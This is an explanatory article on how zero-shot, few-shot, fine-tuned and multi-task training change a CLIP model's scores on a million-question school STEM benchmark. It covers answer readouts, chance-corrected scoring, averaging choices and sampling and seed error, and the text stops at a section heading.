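# Zero-shot, few-shot, fine-tuned and multi-task scores on school questions: what the gaps show about pretrained models

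## Four ways to adapt a pretrained model, and the school questions used to compare them

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a broad mass of data, usually text or captioned pictures from the internet, before anyone trains it on a particular task. Someone who wants it to answer school science questions can put the questions to it as it stands (zero-shot), give it a few examples first (few-shot), train it further on one subject (fine-tuning), or train it on several subjects together (multi-task training). In *Measuring Vision-Language STEM Skills of Neural Models*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried all four on one model, using a test of about a million school questions. The model's average accuracy ranged from 54.4% to 76.3%, depending on the method.

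An adaptation gap is the difference in score between two of these settings for the same model on the same test. A large gain from a little training doesn't by itself show whether the model learned most of the skill in pretraining or during the added training.

### Pretraining

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a short word or a piece of a word. At each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right one. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the penalty falls from about 3.3 bits to 1 bit. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3 this way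 on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is always the next token in the text. Any school knowledge the model gains is a by-product of this training, because the next word of a geology page is easier to predict if the weights encode some geology.

CLIP, the model in the STEM experiment, learns from pictures and captions. One of its two networks, called encoders, turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained both encoders to tell which text belongs to which image.

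Each training batch contains N matching image-text pairs. The model computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles). This gives an N×N grid with the N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N mismatches everywhere else. Training raises the similarities on the diagonal and lowers the others. As *Generative Models* (2026) sets out, the penalty applies both to matching each image with one of the N texts and to matching each text with one of the N images. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768, so matching an image to its text was in effect a multiple-choice question with 32,768 options.

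CLIP's developers started with a model that predicted the exact words of a picture's caption, but dropped it because it learned too slowly. A cruder word-predicting model learned to recognise objects three times faster, and switching from predicting words to matching texts with pictures made learning another four times faster. Because CLIP learned by matching, it can only score how well a text fits a picture and cannot write an answer.

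### What changes in each setting

The four names cover six procedures, because "few-shot" has two meanings and people sometimes confuse fine-tuning with a lighter, related method called the linear probe.

| Setting | Examples of the task | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | None |
| Few-shot prompting | A few, placed in the input | None |
| Few-shot training | A few per class or skill | Some or all |
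| Linear probe | Anything from a few per class to a full training set | Only those of a small added classifier |
| Fine-tuning | A full training set for one task or subject | Usually all |
| Multi-task training | Training sets for several tasks or subjects, mixed | Usually all |

In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only the question and perhaps an instruction. Brown and colleagues concede that this can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form of answer the questioner wants. Their example is a request for a table of world records for the 200 metre dash, which doesn't specify what the table should contain.

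The same team uses "few-shot" to mean that the input contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by the new question. GPT-3's input could hold 2,048 tokens, which limited the number of examples. This method, called few-shot prompting or in-context learning, doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the examples after it answers.

Shen and colleagues use "few-shot" to mean few-shot training, which changes the model's weights. They draw k questions at random for each skill, which makes far more than k in total, and train CLIP on them. They could hardly have used prompting, because CLIP's text encoder takes at most 76 tokens and CLIP can't generate text to continue a pattern of solved examples.

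Few-shot prompting and few-shot training can give different results from the same data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares language models given the training data in the prompt with models fine-tuned on it, and reports that the prompted models generalise better across various datasets. One known weakness of fine-tuning is that a model trained on "B's mother is A" may fail to answer who A's son is. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning works better when models learn an artificial formal language and are tested on that same language. These findings are compatible, since drawing a new inference from a fact is a different task from recognising more strings of a familiar kind. But few-shot prompting scores and few-shot training scores can't be substituted for each other.

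Fine-tuning continues training the network on examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues. A linear probe leaves the network frozen. The experimenter runs each example through the network and trains a simple classifier on the output vectors. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, then picks the class with the largest sum. Radford and colleagues chose probes to judge CLIP's pretraining because fine-tuning adapts the network to each dataset and can "potentially mask failures" of pretraining. A probe is much less able to compensate for what the network lacks, so its score is a better measure of what the network learned in pretraining.

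The main text of the STEM paper describes its fine-tuning as following CLIP's linear-probe setup, but the appendix describes training CLIP and then answering exactly as in the zero-shot setting, by comparing pictures with texts. That sounds like ordinary fine-tuning. A standard linear probe would also be awkward here because it needs a fixed list of classes, and the answer options change from one school question to the next.

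Multi-task training is fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks. Shen and colleagues pooled the training questions from science, technology, engineering and mathematics and trained a single model on all of them, whereas their ordinary fine-tuning produced one model per subject. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained FLAN, an influential example for language models, on 62 text datasets. They used at most 30,000 examples from each so that the large datasets would not dominate the training.

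However, Shen and colleagues tested their model on the subjects it had trained on, while Wei and colleagues held out whole families of tasks and tested on those. That is why the title of Wei and colleagues' paper can call a fine-tuned model a zero-shot learner. The model had plenty of extra training, but none on the kind of task in the test.

### From a model's output to an answer

CLIP outputs vectors and a language model outputs probabilities for tokens. A rule called the readout converts these outputs into a choice between option A and option B, so a test measures the readout as well as the model.

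Take a question from the STEM experiment: "Which property matches this object?", where the right answer is "Rough". Suppose that the picture shows a pine cone and that the only other option is "Smooth". CLIP's answer comes about like this:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector.
2. The experimenter joins the question to each option, which gives two texts: "Which property matches this object? Rough." and the same with "Smooth."
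3. The text encoder turns each text into a vector.
4. A program computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each text's vector, and the option with the higher value is the answer.

If the similarities are 0.27 for "Rough" and 0.24 for "Smooth", CLIP gets the question right. The absolute values don't matter, and CLIP can't abstain. Radford and colleagues used the same procedure to classify photographs, with texts such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet" in place of the question and option. Those texts look more like captions than a school question followed by an answer does.

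A text-only language model can't take images as input, so Shen and colleagues first ran the images through a captioning model. A caption might be "a brown pine cone on a table". There are then two common ways to get an answer from the language model.

One ranks the options by likelihood. The experimenter puts "Rough" after the caption and question, records the probability the model gives to that text, then does the same with "Smooth". For an option a made of tokens a₁ to aₘ and a question q, the score is

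log P(a | q) = Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁).

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so long options start at a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens on most tasks. On a few, they compare P(a | q) with the probability of the same option after "Answer:" without the question. This helps with correct but oddly worded options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, gives the example of "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to produce than "Bathtub" whatever the question is.

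In the other readout, the model answers with a letter. The prompt lists "A. Rough" and "B. Smooth", and the model's answer is whichever of the tokens "A" and "B" it gives the higher probability. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper behind the widely used MMLU test, applies this rule to four options, with up to five solved examples in the prompt. This is closer to how a person sits an exam, and the length of the answer text no longer matters. But the model also has to connect each letter with the text beside it, which is a small, separate skill. Gu and colleagues recommend scoring every model both ways and keeping the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) does so for the open language model OLMo 2.

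### Why school questions

School questions suit this comparison because much of the sorting it needs, by subject, skill and grade, has already been done. Shen and colleagues' questions mostly follow the US K-12 curriculum (kindergarten to the end of high school). Each is labelled with a subject, one of 448 skills and, except in technology, a grade. An experimenter can use these labels to check whether training helped with classifying triangles but not with predicting heat flow, a difference that a single average would hide. *MDK12-Bench* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 141,320 exam questions more finely, through six layers from the subject down to 6,225 "knowledge points", and adds difficulty labels and exam years. The year is useful because a recent exam is less likely to have been in the pretraining data.

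The other attraction is that children answer these questions too, so there is something to hold a model's score against.

Practice items are the most useful kind of test for comparing all four settings because websites produce many variants of the questions for each skill, enough to train on some and test on others. The STEM dataset comes mostly from one such site, IXL.

Question sets from national and international exams are smaller but have better human data. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025) uses Polish school exams and compares models with students' average results. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) does something similar for Brazilian university entrance exams, including the ENEM, which had more than 4 million candidates in 2024. *PISA-Bench* (2025) uses questions from PISA, the international test of school students, and official difficulty values for some of them to place models roughly on PISA's scale for students.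 *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) draws on released questions from TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8, but leaves out those that depend on pictures. The 2003 round of TIMSS alone covered more than 360,000 students.

Grade-school word problems are another type of question, and GSM8K is the best-known collection of them. These problems usually require a number and offer no options, so the model has to write out an answer and neither of the readouts above applies.

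### Was the skill already there?

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call the two possibilities eliciting and teaching. Fine-tuning elicits a skill when it brings out structure that the model already had but that was hard to reach, and teaches a skill when it has to add something the model lacked to the weights. They think the difference matters for safety as well as for theory. Someone with few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a latent skill, while adding a missing one takes more resources, and the amount needed is easier to predict.

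Brown and colleagues say they use the term "in-context learning" without taking a position on whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from pretraining. Shen and colleagues, however, conclude from the jump in CLIP's score after few-shot training that CLIP had already stored the knowledge and the examples triggered it.

A model that lacks the knowledge a test requires can start with the same score as one that lacks only practice with the answer format, as Donoway and colleagues point out. Gu and colleagues, for example, use a grade-school question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of: (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma or (D) quartz. Suppose two language models both score 25% on questions like this when they have to name a letter, the same as guessing. The first learned a good deal of geology from its pretraining text but did not learn how to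 answer lettered questions. The second learned no geology. Suppose both then reach 70% after fine-tuning on several thousand lettered science questions. Their scores before and after are identical, although the first model mainly learned how to give its answer and the second had to learn the science.

A real model, OLMo-7B-0424, resembled the first model early in its pretraining. Gu and colleagues tested it on MMLU at different points in pretraining, both by its letter answers and by ranking the text of the options. Until roughly 400 billion tokens, its letter answers were no better than chance, but ranking the option text already gave scores above chance. An experimenter who tested it at that stage with letters alone, fine-tuned it on lettered questions and tested it again could easily have credited the fine-tuning with knowledge the model already had.

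## One CLIP model on a million school questions

Shen and colleagues presented the STEM dataset at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They built it mainly to find out how well the models of the time could answer school questions about pictures. Their main text compares only two versions of CLIP, the released model and the fine-tuned one. The few-shot and multi-task scores are in the appendix, along with most of the training details. Some of those details affect how much we can conclude from the scores.

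### The questions

The science, engineering and mathematics questions come from IXL, a website where children practise school subjects one skill at a time. The technology questions come from two quiz sites, Triviaplaza and ProProfs. Shen and colleagues print a sample question from each subject. In the science sample, the pupil has to pick which of two pictured pairs of magnets has the smaller magnetic force between them. The technology sample is a picture of a computer part to identify. In the engineering sample, Vicky soaks some steel in salt water and some in salt water mixed with vinegar to see whether vinegar speeds up the rust, and the pupil has to pick out the experimental group. In the mathematics sample, the pupil has to identify the cross-section of a solid.

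| Subject | Skills | Questions | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 82 | 186,740 | 112,120 | 37,343 | 37,277 |
| Technology | 9 | 8,566 | 5,140 | 1,713 | 1,713 |
| Engineering | 6 | 18,981 | 12,055 | 3,440 | 3,486 |
| Mathematics | 351 | 858,859 | 515,482 | 171,776 | 171,601 |
| Total | 448 | 1,073,146 | 644,797 | 214,272 | 214,077 |

Mathematics makes up 80% of the questions and technology less than 1%, though the average scores below give all four subjects equal weight.

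Every question has a picture, either in the question itself or among the options, because Shen and colleagues dropped text-only questions. They count 1,911,728 images in all. But a question that includes a picture may not require it to answer, as with the question about Vicky's experiment, which is clear from the words alone.

Almost half the questions (46.8%) have two options, and the rest divide about evenly between three and four. Guessing would score 36.9% on average.

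The team says it collected at most 2,000 questions per skill, but that cap would allow only 896,000 questions across the 448 skills, and the dataset has 1,073,146, or about 2,395 per skill. The most likely explanation is that IXL teaches some skills in several grades and the cap applied to each grade separately. "Identify laboratory tools", for instance, appears in grades 5, 6, 7 and 8. The stated grade range, pre-kindergarten to grade 8, is also too narrow, because the skills include some from IXL's algebra 2 and calculus courses.

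About 60% of the questions are for training, 20% for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 20% for the final test. Theguiding split is by question rather than by skill, so the test has new questions on skills that also appear in the training set.

### How the team trained CLIP

OpenAI released CLIP in several sizes. Shen and colleagues used ViT-L/14@336px for the four-way comparison. Its image encoder is a large vision transformer that cuts a 336 by 336 pixel picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

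| Setting | Models | Training questions | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | CLIP as released | None | None |
| Few-shot | One per subject | 16 per skill, for up to 10 passes | 16 |
| Fine-tuned | One per subject | Up to 100,000 | 128 |
| Multi-task | One for all subjects | Up to 200,000 | 128 |

Sixteen questions per skill comes to 1,312 in science, 144 in technology, 96 in engineering and 5,616 in mathematics.

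The other training settings were the same throughout. The team used AdamW, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights. They chose a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00001 from a range of 0.000005 to 0.00005. The learning rate rose gradually over the first tenth of training. A weight decay of 0.2 pulled the weights slightly towards zero at each step. The team stopped each run if its validation score stopped improving, and kept the version with the best validation score.

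That use of the validation set means the few-shot setting relied on far more questions with known answers than its name suggests. In science, CLIP trained on 1,312 questions, but the team picked the best version of the model using another 37,343. A school with only 16 marked questions per skill couldn't repeat the procedure. The effect on the scores is probably modest, since the validation questions only helped to choose between versions and never changed the model's weights directly.

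The amount of fine-tuning data is less clear. According to the main text, each model trained on its subject's entire training set, but the appendix sets a maximum of 100,000 "training samples". If that maximum held, the mathematics model trained on at most about 19% of the 515,482 questions available. It's also unclear whether repeated questions count toward the maximum. If they do, the technology model could have trained on its 5,140 questions about 19 times each, while the mathematics model could have reached the maximum without repeating any.

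The training settings suggest that Shen and colleagues trained CLIP itself rather than only a linear probe. They used a gradual warm-up and batches of 128, neither of which is needed for logistic regression, the method Radford and colleagues used to fit their probes. Shen and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on VQA, a separate set of questions about pictures, and the scores changed. A small classifier fitted to school answers would have been no use there. It's reasonable to treat the fine-tuned scores as coming from a model whose own weights had changed, though the description of the setup doesn't specify whether both encoders changed or what loss the training minimised.

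### The four sets of scores

These are the accuracies on the test set, in per cent:

| Subject | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 50.3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| Technology | 68.7 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 60.4 |
| Engineering | 55.1 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 73.4 |
| Mathematics | 43.6 | 63.2 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Average | 54.4 | 67.8 | 76.3 | 74.5 |

Most of the improvement is in science and mathematics. Fine-tuning added 36.7 points in science and 34.8 in mathematics, an average of almost 36. It added 3.2 points in technology and 12.6 in engineering, an average of 7.9. Shen and colleagues also report 7.9 in their main text, but they put the average for science and mathematics at 30, which doesn't match their table.

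Training on 16 questions per skill gave CLIP about two thirds of the fine-tuning gain in science and a little over half in mathematics. The team also tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 questions per skill. More questions generally gave better scores, but in technology, one or two per skill made CLIP worse than it was without this training. Technology has nine skills, so CLIP was trained on only 9 or 18 questions, and the team suspects that it overfitted to them.

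The multi-task model scored within a point of the separate models in science and mathematics. It beat the separate engineering model by 5.7 points. In technology, it scored 11.5 points below the separate model and also below the zero-shot score.

I wouldn't put weight on the small differences in technology.

The technology test has only 1,713 questions, so the margin of error on each score is about 2.2 points either way, the same size as the few-shot gain. In science and mathematics, the margin is about half a point or less. The team reports one score per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much a different random draw of 16 questions would have changed the score.

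The wording of the zero-shot questions made a similar difference. The team tried five ways of combining the question with an option, and the average ranged from 52.2% to 54.4%, a difference they call marginal. The range was wider within single subjects. Engineering scored 49.6% with the answer placed before the question and 55.1% with the answer after it. In technology, adding "Choose the best answer:" between the question and the option raised the zero-shot score to 70.7%, 0.2 points below the few-shot score, which required training on 144 questions. In science, none of the five wordings scored above 50.3%, so the 24.9-point few-shot gain there is far too large to be explained by the choice of wording.

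Training on school questions helped CLIP only a little on VQA, which tests general questions about pictures. The released model scored 24.7%, the science model 27.3% and the technology model 26.5%. The engineering and mathematics models gained 0.2 points or less, even though the mathematics model had improved by almost 35 points on IXL's questions.

### Other models, and other sizes of CLIP

Shen and colleagues trained only CLIP, but they also ran the test zero-shot on several other models. The language models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo received captions in place of the pictures. UNITER, a vision-language model from 2020, received the pictures.

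| Subject | Guessing | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | UNITER | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 38.6 | 47.1 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Technology | 25.0 | 22.1 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 68.7 |
| Engineering | 44.9 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.1 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 43.2 | 43.6 |
| Average | 36.9 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 45.9 | 54.4 |

CLIP has the best average only because of its technology score. On the other three subjects, CLIP and UNITER both average 49.7%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo averages 56.6%. Many technology questions ask for the name of a logo, a cable or a computer part. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the internet, where such things are common, whereas a short automatic caption is unlikely to name a logo's brand.

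The result was reversed in engineering, where GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 74.6% without seeing any pictures, more than CLIP did even after training. The team attributes this to the text containing most of the information in these questions, as it does in Vicky's experiment. CLIP may also have been at a disadvantage because some engineering questions include a passage of about 100 words, which is more than its text encoder can process. The team doesn't say how it handled these passages in its description of the setup.

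A much simpler method tested whether word overlap reveals the answers. It used GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors, to pick the option whose words were closest in meaning to the question and caption. It averaged 37.6%, barely better than guessing.

The team also tested nine versions of CLIP, with roughly 100 million to 600 million weights. They report that accuracy rises with size and then levels off, but the rise is slight. The smallest version, RN50, averaged 52.9% and the largest, RN50x64, averaged 54.9%, and some versions in between did worse than the smallest. In mathematics, all nine scored between 42.8% and 44.3%. The team concludes from this plateau that better results would take new model designs or training methods as well as larger models. All nine versions learned by matching pictures with captions, so the plateau is evidence only about that training method.

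The models in this experiment date from 2021 to 2023, apart from a few older baselines. The paper's claim that "current" models are far behind elementary school pupils applies to those models, not to later ones. The dataset also lacks a running record of later progress. The team withheld the test answers and set up a public leaderboard to score new entries, but a later copy of the page, stemdataset's *stem-leaderboard* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows only a runtime error.

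### Grades and single skills

The models' scores stay roughly flat from pre-kindergarten to grade 8, although children find grade 8 questions harder than grade 1 questions. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because a model trains on all grades at once, while a child works up through them. That may explain the fine-tuned model's scores, but the zero-shot models' scores are also flat, and those models had no training on the dataset's graded questions. A simpler explanation is that grades reflect what is hard for children, which is different from what is hard for CLIP.

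Results for individual skills support this. The team simulated IXL's online exercises for a sample of skills and recorded the SmartScore, IXL's practice score, which starts at 0, rises with correct answers and falls with wrong ones.

| Skill | Guessing | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count on ten frames up to 10 (kindergarten) | 15 | 2 | 49 |
| Shapes of everyday objects (pre-kindergarten) | 67 | 96 | 96 |
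| Ordinal numbers up to 10th (grade 2) | 32 | 61 | 28 |
| Classify matter as solid, liquid or gas (grade 2) | 28 | 40 | 100 |
| Nets of three-dimensional figures (grade 4) | 68 | 40 | 99 |
| Classify triangles (grade 6) | 47 | 38 | 45 |
| Determine continuity using graphs (calculus) | 36 | 63 | 80 |

A ten frame is a grid of ten boxes, some with a counter inside, used to teach small children to count. Zero-shot CLIP scored 2 on ten-frame questions and 63 on a calculus skill. Fine-tuning raised some skills close to 100, but it left triangles below the score for guessing and lowered the score on ordinal numbers.

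Single entries in this table are not very reliable. On "evaluate tests of engineering design solutions", the fine-tuned model scored 100 in the grade 6 version and 0 in the grade 7 version. But the unevenness also appears in the ordinary accuracies, which cover all 448 skills. Zero-shot CLIP was close to 100% on a few skills, such as recognising circles and cones, and many more reached that level after fine-tuning. Others, such as describing how a shape has moved or turned, were hard both before and after fine-tuning.

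### Confidence

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Zero-shot CLIP was overconfident on the school questions, and its confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right. Fine-tuning brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

CLIP doesn't report a confidence, so Shen and colleagues calculated one with the softmax function, which turns the similarities for the options into probabilities that add up to 1. In the invented pine cone example, the similarities were 0.27 for "Rough" and 0.24 for "Smooth". CLIP normally multiplies its similarities by a factor learned in pretraining, about 100 in the released models, so the confidence in "Rough" is

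1 / (1 + e^(−100 × (0.27 − 0.24))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.95.

A difference of 0.03 thus becomes 95% confidence. Without the factor of 100, it would become about 51%, and CLIP could hardly have looked overconfident, so the team presumably kept the factor. The factor suited the task of finding one caption among 32,768, but pretraining never adjusted it for choosing between two answers such as "Rough" and "Smooth". Fine-tuning may therefore have improved calibration partly by changing the scale of the similarities, which can happen without the model learning any science.

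### What CLIP got wrong

The team took 25 of zero-shot CLIP's wrong answers in mathematics and 25 in science and sorted them by hand according to likely cause.

| Mathematics | Share | Science | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical common sense, such as area formulas and symmetry | 36% | Comparing objects or properties | 40% |
| Calculation | 24% | Scientific common sense | 32% |
| Counting | 16% | Directions, such as push and pull | 20% |
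| Reading a table or graph | 12% | Reading a table or graph | 8% |
| Transformations, such as rotating a solid | 12% | | |

The samples are so small that each wrong answer counts for 4 percentage points. The causes are also the team's interpretation, since CLIP gives no reasoning to check. Still, many of the science errors were on very simple questions, such as in which of two pairs the magnets are further apart.

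Shen and colleagues also list the five skills with the most errors after fine-tuning. In mathematics, the error rates on these skills were 73.8% to 76.8%. The sample question for each skill has four options, so guessing would give an error rate of 75%. CLIP therefore did no better than guessing on these skills, even after training on up to 100,000 questions. Three of the skills involve reading words or numbers in a picture, for example to find which school has the fewest swings or which meeting ends at noon. The other two involve no such reading and ask what fraction of a full turn an angle makes, and whether a drawing shows a point, a line, a ray or a line segment.

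In science, the two skills with the highest error rates, 69.1% and 60.1%, use Punnett squares, which are grids that show which genes offspring can inherit. Predicting temperature changes comes next at 55.0%. The rate then drops to 21.1% for whether two magnets attract or repel and 16.2% for the direction of heat flow.

Accuracy fell slightly as questions got longer, up to about 70 tokens, with or without training. Beyond that length, the trained models improved again. The team suspects that the longer questions contain some bias that the models learned to use, but few questions are that long, so the effect on the overall scores would be small.

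## Chance, averages and human scores: how scoring changes the gaps

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's average on the STEM test by about 22 points. The same answers give a gain of about 57 points when the scoring corrects for guessing and weights every question, rather than every subject, equally. Both figures are correct. A different scoring rule can shrink or even reverse some of the smaller gaps between settings.

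### Correcting for guessing

Random guessing would score 38.6% in science, 25.0% in technology, 44.9% in engineering and 39.1% in mathematics. These scores differ because technology questions have four options each, while engineering questions average 2.5. A score of 50% is therefore twice the chance level in technology but only slightly above it in engineering.

Chance-corrected accuracy puts the subjects on a common scale, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 100%:

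corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

For zero-shot CLIP in mathematics, this is (43.6 − 39.1) / (100 − 39.1) = 4.5 / 60.9, or 7.4%.

The formula is for a test-taker who knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With accuracy and chance also written as fractions, accuracy is k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the corrected score.

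| Subject | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 19.1 | 59.6 | 78.8 | 77.7 |
| Technology | 58.3 | 61.2 | 62.5 | 47.2 |
| Engineering | 18.5 | 30.9 | 41.4 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics | 7.4 | 39.6 | 64.5 | 63.4 |

Within a subject, the correction multiplies every gap by the same factor, so it can't change which setting does best. The factor is 1.33 in technology and 1.81 in engineering, so comparisons between subjects do change. Zero-shot CLIP's raw score is almost 5 points higher in engineering than in science, but the corrected scores are about level. Its technology score is 25 points above its mathematics score before correction and 51 points above it after. After fine-tuning, the mathematics score is 6.5 points above the technology score before correction and 2 points above it after.

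Real models sometimes neither know the answer nor guess at random. One that can rule out two of four options will beat chance without knowing the answer, and one that systematically prefers wrong options can score below chance. GPT-3's 22.1% in technology becomes −3.9% after correction for chance.

Shen and colleagues found that zero-shot and few-shot CLIP did worse on questions with more options, while the fine-tuned and multi-task models did not. They concluded that the fully trained models were solving the questions rather than guessing. But a model that knows 64.5% of the answers and guesses the rest should still score 82% with two options and 73% with four. If its accuracy stays the same, it must know more of the answers to the four-option questions. That is quite possible, since questions with different numbers of options often test different skills, but it makes steady accuracy weaker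 evidence that the models have stopped guessing.

### Averaging by subject or by question

Because Shen and colleagues' average gives the four subjects equal weight, one technology question affects it as much as 100 mathematics questions.

The alternative is to count every question equally. For zero-shot CLIP, that gives

(50.3 × 37,277 + 68.7 × 1,713 + 55.1 × 3,486 + 43.6 × 171,601) / 214,077 ≈ 45.2%.

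| Average | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | Multi-task | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | 54.4 | 67.8 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 21.9 |
| By question | 45.2 | 65.3 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 34.5 |
| By subject, chance-corrected | 25.8 | 47.8 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 36.0 |
| By question, chance-corrected | 10.1 | 43.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 56.6 |

Averaging over questions instead of subjects lowers CLIP's zero-shot score and raises its fine-tuned score, because mathematics makes up 80% of the questions and was CLIP's worst subject before fine-tuning and its second best afterwards. Zero-shot CLIP scores higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo when averaged by subject (54.4% to 49.0%) but slightly lower when averaged by question (45.2% to 46.2%).

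The average by question describes this dataset, which is mostly mathematics because IXL supplied 351 mathematics skills. The average by subject is closer to what people usually mean by "STEM", but it gives nine technology skills as much weight as those 351. The separate subject scores are more useful than either average for comparing the four settings.

Neither average is a good guide to school subjects in general. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) examines a similar problem in language tests that average over many languages. The standard error of the average (its typical error from random sampling) was mostly 0.1 to 0.5 points when the analysis kept the list of languages fixed, but at least 0.5 points, and in many cases much larger, when it treated the languages as a random sample. CLIP's gains from fine-tuning ranged from 3.2 to 36.7 points. If the four subjects were a random sample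 of school subjects, the standard error of the average gain would be about 8 points, so the average would be a poor guide to how much fine-tuning could add in another subject, such as geography.

### Sampling error in the technology scores

The margin of about 2.2 points on each technology score allows for luck in the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. For a score p on n questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is

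√(p(1 − p) / n).

Zero-shot CLIP scored 68.7% on 1,713 technology questions, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 2.2 points.

The gap between two scores has a wider margin of error than either score alone, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. In technology, the margin for a gap is about 3.1 points. The few-shot gain of 2.2 points and the 1.0-point difference between few-shot and fine-tuned CLIP are well within this margin, while the fine-tuning gain of 3.2 points is just outside it. The multi-task model scores 8.3 points below zero-shot, a gap too large for this kind of error to explain. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, similarly warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions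 is often within the noise.

This margin may be too wide, because all four versions of CLIP answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. Comparing their answers question by question would remove some of the chance variation they share. Shen and colleagues don't report that comparison, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb based on over 100,000 pairs of language models. On many tests, the standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. If CLIP behaves similarly, the margin shrinks to about 2.2 points. The fine-tuning gain would then be larger than the margin, and the few-shot gain would be about equal to it.

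The margin could also be too narrow. The formula assumes that questions are independent, but a model that confuses two kinds of cable may get several technology questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. If the same happened in technology, the margin on a gap would be between 9 and 10 points, larger than even the multi-task model's drop below zero-shot. The margin needs to be this wide only for conclusions about technology questions in general, rather than about these nine skills alone.

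### What one training run leaves out

In mathematics, the fine-tuned model beat the multi-task model by 0.7 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because its margin of error is under 0.3 points with 171,601 questions. But the gap could still be due to chance variation in training.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the questions and, in the few-shot setting, which 16 questions per skill the model is trained on. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two runs with different seeds produce different models. The STEM results include only one score per setting, so they don't show how much the scores vary between seeds. The zero-shot score doesn't vary in this way, because the released CLIP is always the same model.

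In other studies, the variation between seeds has ranged from negligible to large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. On 1,000 questions, the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences between training methods that they were trying to interpret. They calculate that reliably detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs per method. CLIP's fine-tuning gain in technology was also 3.2 points.

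CLIP's own scores can vary much less between runs. *MonoIR-RS* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a smaller CLIP model on matching infrared remote-sensing images with text. The average recall, which measures how often the right match appears near the top of the list, was 11.90, 11.89 and 11.86.

The size of the training set is only a rough guide to how much scores will vary between runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.2 on another, where some runs had probably failed to learn the task. Smaller training sets tended to give more variation, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). CLIP's few-shot technology run, with 144 questions, may have been unstable, but the size of the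 training set alone doesn't show that it was.

Even modest variation between seeds would matter for the closest results. If different seeds moved the fine-tuned technology score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on the fine-tuning gain, treating the scores as independent, would widen from 3.1 to 3.6 points, which is more than the gain itself. The gains of 20 points or more in science and mathematics would exceed the margin of error even with as much variation as in the Greek experiment.

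Researchers would still need to calculate sampling error even if they did more training runs. As Wang notes, models trained with different seeds answer the same questions, so the spread of their scores can't show how different questions would have changed the result.

### Where the "average elementary student" comes from

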